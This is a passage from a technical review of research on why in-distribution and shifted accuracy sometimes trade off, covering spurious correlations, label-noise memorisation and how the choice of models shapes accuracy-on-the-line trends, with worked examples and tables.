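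Nagarajan and colleagues proved bounds on this reliance for any task that meets their constraints with B = 1. Let r be the length of the smallest core weight vector that separates the minority, divided by the length of the smallest one that separates all the data. The spurious weight then satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1.

At r = 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the spurious feature lowers a score by twice that weight, so an example at the margin of 1 drops to −0.2 or lower and the classifier gets it wrong. The lower bound is uninformative once r reaches 0.25, and at r = 0.9 the spurious weight is at most 0.11. As the correlation in the training data grows, the minority shrinks and r falls, so the classifier relies more on the spurious feature. In the MNIST task, the max-margin classifier's shifted accuracy did fall steadily as the training correlation increased, even though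 the core features were enough to separate the data.

A second mechanism, statistical skew, comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. It affects even the four-point data, where the max-margin solution is harmless. With an exponential loss and B = 1, continuous-time gradient descent follows

dw/dt = e^(−w) · [p·e^(−s) + (1 − p)·e^s] and ds/dt = e^(−w) · [p·e^(−s) − (1 − p)·e^s].

Both weights start at zero, so the spurious weight initially grows at a rate of 2p − 1 and the core weight at a rate of 1. The spurious weight levels off where the second bracket is zero, at s = ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), while the core weight keeps growing roughly like ln t. For p = 0.9, the spurious weight settles near 1.1, and the ratio s/w falls only from about 0.17 at t = 1,000 to about 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the ratio decays logarithmically in this way for every easy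 task without geometric skew, and that it converges more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

This residual weight doesn't always cause errors. In the four-point example, the core weight exceeds the spurious weight throughout training, so flipping the spurious feature never changes a prediction. Errors appear only if the core evidence is weak or the spurious feature becomes larger after the shift. Nagarajan and colleagues varied both the correlation and the size of the spurious feature when they tested neural networks. To isolate the statistical effect, they took two copies of the same images, one with the spurious feature aligned with the label and one with it opposed, and duplicated the aligned copy until the ratio was 10 to 1, which leaves the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the unbalanced data were less robust than networks trained on the balanced data, on both MNIST and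 CIFAR-10 tasks.

In these easy tasks, unlike in the two-feature example, core features determine the label, so a core-only classifier is also perfect in distribution and relying on spurious features gains nothing there. Classifiers that rely on spurious features to different degrees will all have in-distribution accuracy close to 100% but different accuracies under shift, so plotting shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy gives a vertical line. An inverse trend across well-trained classifiers requires core features to leave some errors that spurious features can correct.

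The degree of reliance also depends on training choices. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger learning rates make models more robust to spurious correlations in tasks of the easy kind. Using several training distributions can also help. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the cases it gives an 80% probability have the predicted label. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* shows that if a linear classifier is calibrated on more than 2k distributions, where k is the number of spurious features, its weights on those features must be zero, except for coincidental choices of distributions. In the two-feature example, two distributions with different values of ρ are enough, but one is not, because the reliability of a given score depends on ρ unless b = 0.

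### Shifts that penalise reliance on spurious features

A benchmark for robustness to spurious correlations should reward models that avoid them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) formalize this requirement in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They call a shift well specified if, under that shift, the best predictor that uses only core features outperforms the best in-distribution predictor. Otherwise, ignoring spurious features gives no advantage on the shifted test set.

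An earlier statement of the condition comes from Salaudeen et al., in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*: the relation between the non-causal features and the label must either reverse or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio after the shift. The two-feature example puts a number on "sufficiently". The best in-distribution classifier has b = ρ and a shifted probit accuracy of (1 + ρρ′)/√(1 + ρ²), while the core-only classifier always has 1. The shift is therefore well specified exactly when

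ρ′ < (√(1 + ρ²) − 1) / ρ.

| ρ before the shift | Best in-distribution accuracy | Well specified if ρ′ is below | Share of the relation that must disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 0.24 | 53% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 0.41 | 59% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 0.62 | 69% |

Well-specified shifts are thus a narrower category than shifts with an inverse stretch. At ρ = 1 and ρ′ = 0.5, the shift halves the spurious relation, and shifted accuracy falls as b rises from 0.5 to 1. The best in-distribution classifier still has 1.5 points higher shifted accuracy than the core-only one, so using the feature helps overall.

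Salaudeen and colleagues then prove that well-specified shifts almost never coincide with a perfect linear trend between the two accuracies. They conclude that a strong positive correlation should not appear on such shifts. Most of the benchmarks they examined do show one, so they argue that those benchmarks are misspecified.

The fixed-b population tests this reasoning. When ρ = 1 and ρ′ is 0, which is well below the limit of 0.41, the best in-distribution classifier scores 92.1% before the shift and 76.0% after it, compared with 84.1% for the core-only classifier, so the shift is well specified. If every classifier in the population has b = 1 and a different weight c on the nuisance feature, they all lie exactly on a rising line of slope 1/2. With b = 1, every value of ρ′ between −1 and 0.41 gives a well-specified shift and a perfect rising line, with a slope that depends on ρ′.

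If a line of any slope counts, the theorem can't hold for populations like this one. Whether the accuracies fall on a line depends on whether the classifiers differ in the relative weight they give to core and spurious features. Suppose, at the other extreme, that the population contains every linear classifier with weights 1, b and c, and that all of them lie on one line a′ = m·a + k. As c grows without limit, both accuracies approach 50%, so k must be 0. When b = 0, the two accuracies are equal, so m must be 1. The remaining classifiers then fit only if ρ′ = ρ, meaning there was no shift. With b unrestricted, any change in the spurious relation therefore rules out a perfect line, whether or not the shift is well specified.

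Actual populations presumably fall between these extremes, where the correlation can be strong without the points lying exactly on a line. With ρ = 1 and ρ′ = 0 as before, nine classifiers that combine b = 0.5, 1 or 1.5 with c = 0, 2 or 4 vary threefold in their relative weight on the spurious feature. The correlation between their probit accuracies is still 0.88, because most of the variation comes from c. The classifier with the highest in-distribution accuracy gets 76.0% under shift, while another of the nine gets 81.4% and the core feature alone would give 84.1%. A strong positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark fails to penalise spurious features, since it may only mean that the models on the plot rely on those features to a similar degree.

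Measurements on ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is spuriously related to the label, fit this reading. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports that ordinary training on 500 examples gave 69.0% accuracy under shift, compared with 82.0% for a predictor that couldn't use colour. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90.0% and 93.0%. The ordinary classifier gained 21 points from the extra data, and more data would normally raise in-distribution accuracy too. The gap between the two predictors also narrowed from 13 points to 3, so the extra examples may have reduced the reliance on colour as well as the noise.

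Other benchmarks give indirect evidence that some model populations do vary in their reliance on spurious features. *ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluated methods that predict a model's accuracy under shift. The methods failed on subpopulation shifts where the subgroups came from a strong spurious correlation between an attribute and the class. When the subgroups were instead single object categories from PACS, an image collection that spans several visual styles, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy, averaged over five methods, was between 0.64 and 0.79 for each category. Changing the mix of subgroups was evidently not enough to make the predictions fail. The check in the definition is a more direct way to find out whether a given shift penalises reliance on a spurious feature, because it trains one predictor with the feature and one without it, then compares them on labelled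 shifted data.

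## Label noise combined with irrelevant features

The nuisance feature in the two-feature example kept the same distribution after the shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (AISTATS 2025), Sanyal and colleagues study shifts that move the nuisance features. They argue that interpolating wrong labels gives these features enough weight for such a shift to reverse the trend.

### How memorised labels turn into errors

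Suppose a few cats in the training set are labeled "dog". Their muzzles look like those of the other cats, so a model can't fit both the wrong labels and the correct ones using muzzle shape alone. To reach zero training error, it must also use other features that distinguish the mislabeled photographs, such as an odd exposure or the values of a few pixels. With thousands of irrelevant features available, some combination will nearly always separate these photographs from the rest.

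On fresh data from the training distribution, these extra weights do limited harm, because the nuisance features vary independently and their contributions to the score partly cancel. If k nuisance features each have variance s² and a weight of size t, they add s²kt² to the variance of the score. But if a shift moves each feature by a distance v against the sign of its weight, the changes add up and the score falls by vkt. The harm therefore depends on the sum of the squared weights in distribution, but on the sum of their absolute values under this shift.

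Three hypothetical classifiers show the difference. Each gives weight 1 to a core feature with mean +1 or −1, depending on the class, and variance 0.15. The nuisance features have variance 0.1, and the shift moves each by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score.

| Nuisance features used | Weight of each | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted, positive class | Shifted, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
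| 10 | 0.3 | 97.9% | 69.5% | 84.7% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 98.9% | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 99.2% | 27.5% | 63.8% |

Reducing the ten weights from 0.3 to 0.2 improves both accuracies. Spreading still smaller weights over 100 features gives the best accuracy in distribution but the worst under shift. Shifted accuracy is worst because the absolute weights add up to 5, compared with 3 for the ten weights of 0.3. The shift lowers every score, so it cannot flip a correct negative prediction. If the classes are equally common, shifted accuracy therefore falls towards 50% rather than zero.

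### The theorem and its three conditions

Sanyal and colleagues consider a linear classifier in a setting where the core features alone determine the correct label. The shift replaces each input x by x + δ, where δ leaves the core features unchanged and moves the nuisance features at random, by ν on average. Let k be the number of nuisance features to which the classifier gives a non-zero weight. The theorem requires three conditions:

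- **Bounded nuisance weights.** Each of these k weights has an absolute value between τ and M.
- **Negative alignment.** The average shift lowers the score by at least γ times the sum of the absolute nuisance weights. In symbols, −Σwᵢνᵢ ≥ γΣ|wᵢ|, with γ above zero.
- **Small margins.** No input has a positive score above τγk.

The components of δ must also be independent, with tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ. Theorem 1 then states that, for every input with a positive score, the shift makes the score zero or negative with probability at least

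1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

and C is the largest positive score.

The proof compares the average fall in the score, which is at least τγk, with the random part of the fall, which has a standard deviation of at most σM√k. As k increases, the first bound grows faster than the second. Γ is half the square of (τγk − C)/(σM√k), the number of these standard deviations by which the average fall exceeds the largest score.

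With τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the bound rises steeply with the number of nuisance features:

| Nuisance features k | Average fall, at least | Random part, at most | Γ | Lower bound on error | Lower bound if the shift is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 400 | 20 | 4 | 10.1 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

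With fewer than 40 nuisance features, the margins are too large and the theorem does not apply. The last column shows how conservative the general bound is. The errors in the table are for inputs that the classifier correctly labels as positive, so the overall error rate also depends on how common these inputs are.

### From one model's error to a trend

The theorem bounds the error of a single model. An inverse trend follows only if some factor that varies across the models raises both in-distribution accuracy and the nuisance weights. Sanyal and colleagues propose training set size as this factor. At a noise rate of 20%, 300 examples include about 60 wrong labels and 3,000 include about 600. The larger set has more wrong labels to memorise, but its correct labels also give better evidence about the core feature, so in-distribution accuracy can still rise.

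Proposition 3 is meant to connect wrong labels to nuisance weights. Each training target equals a single core feature, multiplied by −1 if the label is wrong. The model is the minimum-norm interpolator, the linear model with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the targets exactly. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − β, a vector of nuisance weights must be longer than C₀ to reproduce the pattern of right and wrong labels, coded as +1 and −1, without the core feature. Then, with probability at least 0.9 − β, the interpolator's largest nuisance weight is at least a constant multiple of C₀.

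This does not establish the first condition of the theorem, which requires a lower limit τ on the *smallest* nuisance weight. The set-up also doesn't support Sanyal and colleagues' argument that C₀ must be small when the labels are clean. The nuisance features are independent standard normal variables, so reproducing a list of n signs takes weights of the same typical length whether or not any of the signs are negative.

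A direct calculation in the same setting supports the mechanism, though it is not in their paper. Suppose the core feature has mean 3 and variance 1, and there are twice as many nuisance features as training examples. In large samples with clean labels, the interpolator has a core weight of about 0.91 and nuisance weights with a total length of about 0.29. With 20% wrong labels, the core weight falls to 0.55 and the nuisance length rises to 2.5.

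Negative alignment is the most demanding condition. Suppose all 400 nuisance features have weights of size 0.1 and the shift moves each feature by 0.5. If every feature moves against the sign of its weight, the score falls by 20. If the directions are unrelated to the weights, the score typically changes by only about 1 and is as likely to rise as to fall. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights and that a slight misalignment is enough. In this example, however, chance misalignment is usually too small to cancel a score of 2.

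There is little reason to expect memorised labels alone to produce a stronger alignment, because the resulting weights depend on accidental details of particular training examples. A spurious correlation could produce one, because many models would then put weight on the same features with the same signs. A shift that reversed the correlation would lower the accuracy of all these models.

### The simulation and the image experiments

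Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one core feature and 299 nuisance features, flipped 20% of the training labels by default, and fitted logistic regressions with an ℓ1 penalty. They scored the models against correct labels. When the training labels were noisy, models trained on more data used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights on average. In-distribution accuracy rose as the training set grew, but accuracy under shift fell. Without label noise, both accuracies rose and followed the usual linear trend. As the noise rate increased, the relationship between them became nearly inverse.

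In this simulation, Sanyal and colleagues used a different shift for each trained classifier, moving the nuisance features by 0.25 on average against the signs of its weights. Each point on the plot therefore has its own shifted distribution, whereas all the points in an ImageNetV2 plot share one, so the test resembles an adversarial attack more than a new data source. When the researchers varied the angle between the shift and the direction that most reduces the score, the inverse trend appeared at angles below 45° and became a rising one as the angle approached 90°. With clean labels, the trend was rising at every angle.

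The image experiments use fixed shifts, which makes them better evidence about model selection. In the first experiment, networks learned to tell whether a coloured MNIST digit was below five. Colour matched the label in 35% of the examples in one training group and 70% in another, but in only 10% of the test examples. Sanyal and colleagues varied the width of three-layer networks from 16 to 2,048 units and trained them to zero error. In-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together at the two lower noise rates, but at the two higher rates shifted accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose.

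In the second experiment, Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks to recognise five kinds of site, such as military facilities, in satellite photographs from five regions of the world. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, varied the architecture, width, learning rate and weight decay, and added label noise with probability 0.5. In 90% of the training examples, the photograph came from a region assigned to that kind of site. The shifted examples came from the original benchmark's test set, which contains photographs from later years. Miller and colleagues had found a close linear trend for this kind of shift.

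Among the networks that interpolated the noisy labels, accuracy under shift fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. The trend was positive among those that interpolated clean labels, so the link between region and label was not enough on its own to reverse it. The trend was also positive, though weaker, among networks trained on noisy labels without interpolating them. These networks avoided interpolation through early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller widths, so memorisation was not the only difference between them and the interpolating networks.

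When Sanyal and colleagues removed the link between region and label but kept the label noise, in-distribution and shifted accuracy were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that an inverse trend appears in these image datasets only when there is a spurious correlation. This fits the problem with alignment, since memorised weights with no common direction would scatter the models' accuracies under shift without reversing their order. The result also means the image experiments don't confirm the effect of nuisance features alone.

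### Why noise favours spurious features

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, explain why wrong labels should make a model rely more on an available spurious correlation. They consider linear classifiers with far more nuisance features than training examples, and assume that the core features separate the correct labels perfectly. A spurious feature agrees with the correct label in a fraction p of training examples. One classifier uses only core features and another only spurious features, and each reaches zero training error by memorising the examples its rule gets wrong.

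With a noise rate of η and n examples, the core classifier must memorise all ηn wrong labels. The spurious classifier must memorise the correctly labelled minority and the mislabelled majority, a total of n[1 − p + (2p − 1)η]. A mislabelled minority example costs it nothing, because the wrong label happens to agree with the spurious feature. For 1,000 examples and p = 0.9, the counts are:

| Noise rate η | Core classifier memorises | Spurious classifier memorises | Advantage of the core classifier |
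|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 180 | 80 |
| 25% | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 40% | 400 | 420 | 20 |

Each memorised example adds roughly the same amount c to the sum of squared weights, because the nuisance values of different examples are nearly perpendicular in high dimension. Let W_core and W_spurious be the sums of squared weights that the two classifiers put on their core and spurious features respectively. Qiao and Low's theorem states that the spurious classifier has the smaller total, with high probability, if

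W_core − W_spurious ≥ n(1 − p)(1 − 2η)c.

Gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the smallest weights that separate the training data, so it will then favour the spurious classifier over the core one. For example, let n = 1,000, p = 0.9, c = 0.01, W_core = 1.7 and W_spurious = 1. With clean labels, the right-hand side is 1.0, which is more than the gap of 0.7 between W_core and W_spurious, so the core classifier has the smaller weights. At a noise rate of 25%, the right-hand side falls to 0.5, and the spurious classifier has the smaller weights. The switch happens at a noise rate of 15%.

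The theorem compares only these two extremes, and Qiao and Low acknowledge that a mixture of core and spurious features can have smaller weights than either. In their simulation, with p = 0.99, adding noise gradually tilted the learned boundary towards the spurious features and greatly increased error on the minority. In the two-feature example, this corresponds to a larger weight b on the spurious feature.

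This reasoning explains a loss of shifted accuracy better than it explains an inverse trend. Because the core features determine the correct label, relying on the spurious ones lowers in-distribution accuracy too. Models trained at higher noise rates should therefore be less accurate on both distributions, so shifted accuracy should rise with in-distribution accuracy. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) confirms the in-distribution part for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The network eventually fitted nearly all the training labels at every noise rate tested, but its accuracy on clean test images fell as the rate increased.

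### Whether more data helps

Sanyal and colleagues found that adding noisy data lowers accuracy under distribution shift, while Qiao and Low found the opposite. The right-hand side of Qiao and Low's theorem grows with n because the spurious classifier must memorise each additional minority example. In their simulation, larger training sets reduced error on both majority and minority examples despite the noise.

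The difference probably comes from the shift. Qiao and Low change only the proportions of the majority and minority, so the memorised nuisance weights are applied to the same distribution of nuisance features as before. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation, the shift directly targets those weights, and a larger training set produces more of them.

Results for linear regression suggest what happens between these cases. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs that vary strongly in a few "major" directions, which carry most of the signal, and weakly in very many "minor" ones, which absorb the noise when the model interpolates. The shift may change the inputs in any way but does not depend on the trained model. If the shift does not increase the overall size of the inputs in the minor directions, the excess squared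 error shrinks as fast with sample size as it does in distribution. If the shift increases that size a lot, ridge regression can do much worse, and in some cases its error shrinks no faster than 1/√n instead of 1/n.

A hundred times more data would then reduce the error only about tenfold. Tang and colleagues also show that principal component regression, which discards the minor directions before fitting, keeps the faster rate if the signal lies mainly in the major directions. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) reports that a shift can even lower the error of an interpolating linear model. Whether it does depends on how the variance changes in each direction and how far the number of parameters exceeds the number of examples.

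Scaling up a noisy dataset lowers accuracy under shift only if the shift continues to oppose the nuisance weights as they grow. A spurious correlation might produce such a shift, but an unrelated change in the inputs probably would not.

### Mixed results on real images

If memorisation is the main problem, training methods that resist it should do better after a shift. Qiao and Low tested this with IRM and V-REx, which train on several groups of data and discourage solutions that suit some groups better than others. This discourages memorising a wrong label, which helps only with the group it came from. IRM's penalty also reverses the usual update once the model becomes too confident about an example. On coloured MNIST, accuracy after the shift fell much less with both methods than with ordinary training as noise increased. With 25% noise, models trained with either method had not severely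 memorised the wrong labels even after 20,000 steps, four times the usual length, while ordinarily trained models had.

The advantage was inconsistent on photographs. Waterbirds contains bird pictures in which the background usually matches the kind of bird, and CelebA contains celebrity portraits in which very few of the men are blond. In the versions marked with a plus sign, the methods received only the mixed group each example came from, one of two, and not its exact subgroup. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup, first with the original labels and then with 10% label noise added.

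| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7%, 61.4% | 87.0%, 58.8% | 87.4%, 59.2% |
| CelebA | 88.1%, 63.1% | 88.0%, 59.3% | 89.3%, 60.2% |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5%, 64.6% | 78.5%, 63.3% | 78.3%, 66.6% |
| CelebA+ | 71.7%, 65.4% | 75.4%, 62.4% | 73.9%, 69.9% |

Label noise lowered the accuracy of ordinary training by 25 points on Waterbirds and on CelebA. But IRM did worse than ordinary training on all four noisy datasets, and V-REx did better only on the two plus versions. On four further benchmarks with entirely new domains, ordinary training again did about as well as the specialised methods, and Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, did best.

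Qiao and Low suggest three reasons. First, pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they memorise less; on Waterbirds, memorisation was milder for every method. Second, the spurious features may be no easier to learn than the core ones, in which case the theorem's condition fails. In CelebA, for example, gender may be harder to recognise than hair colour. Third, the strength of the spurious correlation differed by less than two percentage points between the training groups in the plus versions, so IRM and V-REx had little variation between groups to use.

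Later results also favour correcting the labels over changing the training objective. Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025), in *Noise-Aware Generalization*, found that methods designed for new domains were largely ineffective under label noise. They relabelled suspicious examples by comparing them with examples from other domains. On rotated MNIST digits, this raised the share of correct training labels from 76% to 98% and improved in-distribution and shifted accuracy by about 10 points each. The two accuracies would be expected to rise together when models differ mainly in how many wrong labels they learned from.

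### How realistic the noise is

Noise rates of 20% and 50% are high for a curated benchmark, though not unheard of. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues put the share at about 12% for the ImageNet validation set. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cites estimates of 8% to 38.5% for real-world data. Qiao and Low add that an input that lacks the information needed to determine its label has the same effect as a wrong label, so the effective noise rate may be higher than a label audit would show.

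The pattern of label errors may matter more than their rate. Sanyal and colleagues, like Qiao and Low, add wrong labels at random in their experiments, whereas people tend to mislabel unusual or ambiguous images. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected new human labels for the CIFAR training images and found that synthetic noise often doesn't match the patterns of human error.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, used those labels to compare human labelling errors with random label noise. After a majority vote among three annotators, about 9% of the labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. They trained some networks to interpolate the human labels and others to interpolate labels with random errors at the same rates, then tested all of them on adversarial examples. Networks trained with random errors were more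 vulnerable on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

Their explanation is that human errors fall mostly on atypical images, which have few close neighbours, so memorising a wrong label there changes the model's answers on few other images. Random label errors often fall on typical images, which have more close neighbours. Consistent with this, the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a model does on an image when it has not trained on it.

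Adversarial attacks, though not natural shifts, closely match the negative alignment that the theorem requires, because the attacker chooses a change that opposes the model's weights. If human errors add little vulnerability even to these attacks, they should be less likely than random flips to produce an inverse trend. However, the CIFAR-10 result is for an error rate of only 9%, and interpolating human errors at a 40% rate might still do considerable harm. Repeating the satellite experiment with human errors instead of random flips would test this directly.

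## How the choice of models changes the trend

The satellite experiment tested two groups of networks on the same shifted photographs. Networks that had memorised wrong labels followed an inverse trend, while networks that had learned from equally noisy labels without memorising them followed a rising one. The trend therefore depends on both the shift and the models, so calling a shift "linear" or "inverse" means little without specifying the models.

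In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) pruned three architectures trained on CIFAR-10, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights, and fitted a probit-scale line for each architecture. The table gives the average slope, with the average R² in brackets, for traditional pruning and for "initialisation lottery tickets", which keep a subset of the weights of a randomly initialised network.

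| Shift from CIFAR-10 | Traditional pruning | Initialisation lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt test set | 0.85 (0.85) | 0.79 (0.87) |
| Changed brightness | 1.00 (0.96) | 0.97 (0.97) |
| Pixelated images | 0.73 (0.44) | −0.31 (0.33) |
| Gaussian noise | 0.55 (0.16) | −1.16 (0.47) |

The two methods give nearly the same slope on the rebuilt test set and under changed brightness, but slopes with opposite signs on pixelated and noisy images. The fits for pixelated and noisy images are poor, so those slopes are imprecise, but the shifts were the same for both methods.

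### Four patterns and how to read them

Wenzel and colleagues drew their 172 pairs from 36 datasets across ten tasks, with images that included sketches, wildlife photographs and car interiors. They fine-tuned nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, and found four patterns: a rising line, a vertical line, a horizontal line close to zero, and a cloud with no clear trend. Teney and colleagues interpret the rising line as a sign of a mild shift, and the horizontal line as a sign of one so severe that nothing useful carries over. They attribute the vertical line and the cloud to underspecification.

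Under underspecification, several solutions are equally accurate in distribution, and arbitrary factors such as the random seed determine which one a network reaches. A better choice among them would raise accuracy under shift without lowering in-distribution accuracy, whereas under misspecification the same gain requires giving up some in-distribution accuracy.

A vertical line could also arise because the in-distribution test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. Wenzel and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that if it were right, the same networks should do best under every shift, but the ranking looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. This reasoning holds only if networks differ in a single skill. If different shifts depend on different skills, an easy test would hide differences in several of them, and the ranking could still change from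 pair to pair.

They saw no inverse trend, so they recommended maximising in-distribution accuracy to maximise accuracy under distribution shift. In-distribution accuracy was the best predictor among the measures that need only one dataset, but accuracy on other shifted datasets from the same task was a better predictor. The pretrained networks' accuracies on ImageNet and its shifted versions lay almost perfectly on a line, but this pattern did not hold on the new tasks.

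The study's choice of models probably favoured rising trends. It used four combinations of learning rate and training length that included the best-performing models for each architecture, which leaves out many less accurate solutions. The training sets also ranged from ten examples per class to the full dataset, and models that differ mainly in the amount of training data can follow the rising version of the fixed-b line.

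### Inverse trends inside a vertical line

Teney and colleagues looked for what such a selection might miss. Their main dataset was Camelyon17, in which a classifier predicts whether a small image of lymph-node tissue contains tumour, and the shifted images come from a different hospital. They took ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's creators had pretrained with different random seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, a linear classifier, which they retrained with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the data). This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 standard models.

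They then repeated the retraining with a method that pushes models to use different features. It trains 24 linear classifiers in parallel and minimises

classification loss + λ · (sum of gᵢ·gⱼ over all pairs of classifiers and all training images), with λ = 10.

Here gᵢ is the gradient of classifier i's highest class score with respect to the frozen features. For a linear classifier, this gradient is the weights for the class it predicts, so a small sum means that the classifiers' weights point in different or opposite directions. The method produced 24,000 more models.

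Among the standard models from a single pretrained network, in nearly every case shifted accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. Most of this pattern came from differences in the number of epochs, and little came from the retraining seeds. The 24,000 diverse models covered a much wider range, which made the decline obvious. Within this wider range, shifted accuracy also rose with in-distribution accuracy at first, before peaking and then falling.

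The theory of spurious features fits this shape well, because the two-feature example has the same kind of peak. An account with a single skill rules out such a peak. The match is only qualitative, though, because Teney and colleagues did not identify which features of the tissue images the classifiers used.

Teney and colleagues then kept only the standard models trained for ten epochs and put all ten pretrained networks on one plot. The inverse trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line instead, like the one Wenzel and colleagues reported. A hypothetical example with three pretrained networks shows how this happens. Each cell in the table gives shifted accuracy.

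| Pretrained network | 96% in distribution | 97% in distribution | 98% in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| B | 85% | 84% | 83% |
| C | 89% | 88% | 87% |

Within each network, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift is −1. Across all nine models it is only −0.27, which Salaudeen and colleagues would classify as weak rather than inverse. If longer training produces the higher in-distribution accuracy, comparing only models trained for the same number of epochs leaves just the last column, where three models have the same in-distribution accuracy but score 80, 83 and 87% under shift.

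### Are these models too unusual?

Standard models show inverse trends too, but the clearest ones come from classifiers trained with a diversity penalty, which makes them differ from one another. Few engineers would deploy such classifiers. Teney and colleagues reply that an inverse trend depends on the data and on the classifiers a network can represent, and that the penalty merely finds more of those classifiers. They add that they need only one counterexample to show that researchers can't assume a rising trend without checking.

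The narrow range of the standard models is a more serious limitation. In the enlarged plots for one of the unfamiliar hospitals, the models from each pretrained network span only about two percentage points on each axis. Accuracy under shift was near 81% for some networks and near 88% for another. Among these models, picking the right pretrained network would therefore improve shifted accuracy far more than stopping training early. In-distribution accuracy is a poor guide to which network to pick, but following it does little harm.

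Teney and colleagues answer that a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy often results from the experimental design. They criticise a 2023 benchmark study that found no correlation after tuning every method to 98–99% in-distribution accuracy, which covers only a small part of the possible models. They also note that the best models differ by small margins, so a small trade-off can matter when comparing them.

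They tested five further datasets without the diversity penalty, recording both accuracies after every epoch for ten seeds and several standard training methods. Four of the five showed inverse trends to some degree:

- For abstracts of scientific preprints from a different period, sorted into 172 subjects, the trade-off was clear both within and between training methods.
- On Waterbirds, the trade-off appeared both for full fine-tuning and for linear classifiers on frozen features.
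- On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, fine-tuned language models showed a pronounced trade-off. Linear classifiers on the same models' frozen features showed hardly any.
- On yearbook portraits from a different period, the trend was mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

The fifth dataset, hospital records, showed a mostly rising trend. The CivilComments result directly shows two trends under one shift. However, the shifted score for Waterbirds and CivilComments was accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup, and some of the training methods rebalance the data to help those subgroups, so an inverse trend between methods is partly built into the comparison. The trade-off within single training runs is stronger evidence. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how common inverse trends are.

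### Leaving the line during fine-tuning

The number of epochs produced most of the Camelyon17 pattern, so how a model's accuracies change during training matters as well as their final values. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to classify CIFAR-10, and networks pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, to classify ImageNet. After every epoch they measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under distribution shift lies above the trend of ordinary models.

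On the rebuilt test sets, the effective robustness of pretrained networks rose, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and disappeared by the end. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness. Accuracy on both the original and rebuilt test sets kept rising while effective robustness shrank, so this is not an inverse trend. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ordinary models predicts 62.8% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 75% on ImageNet, and 75.2% for one with 85%. A network that improved from 75% to 85% on ImageNet and from 66% to 75.2% on ImageNetV2 would gain 9.2 points under shift but lose all 3.2 points of its effective robustness.

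The size of the peak in effective robustness depended mainly on data. It grew with larger and more varied pretraining sets, larger networks and harder fine-tuning examples, and hardly changed with the learning rate, optimiser or loss function. Forgetting the earlier task does not seem to cause the later decline. When a network continued training on ImageNet while being fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy was 63% instead of 39%, but it retained no more of its effective robustness.

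Whether a network stays above the line also depends on the shift. The JFT network that ended on the line for ImageNetV2 stayed above the line for ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, and for ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions.

The error-similarity account best explains this departure, since the networks above the line had unusually high dominance probabilities. Andreassen and colleagues also collected the 4.8% of images that every ordinary model got wrong. At its peak, the JFT network got 10% of these right (237 images across 198 classes). They infer that pretraining on broad data changes which images are harder for a network, which violates the difficulty account's assumption that all models share one order of difficulty.

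### A trade-off without spurious features

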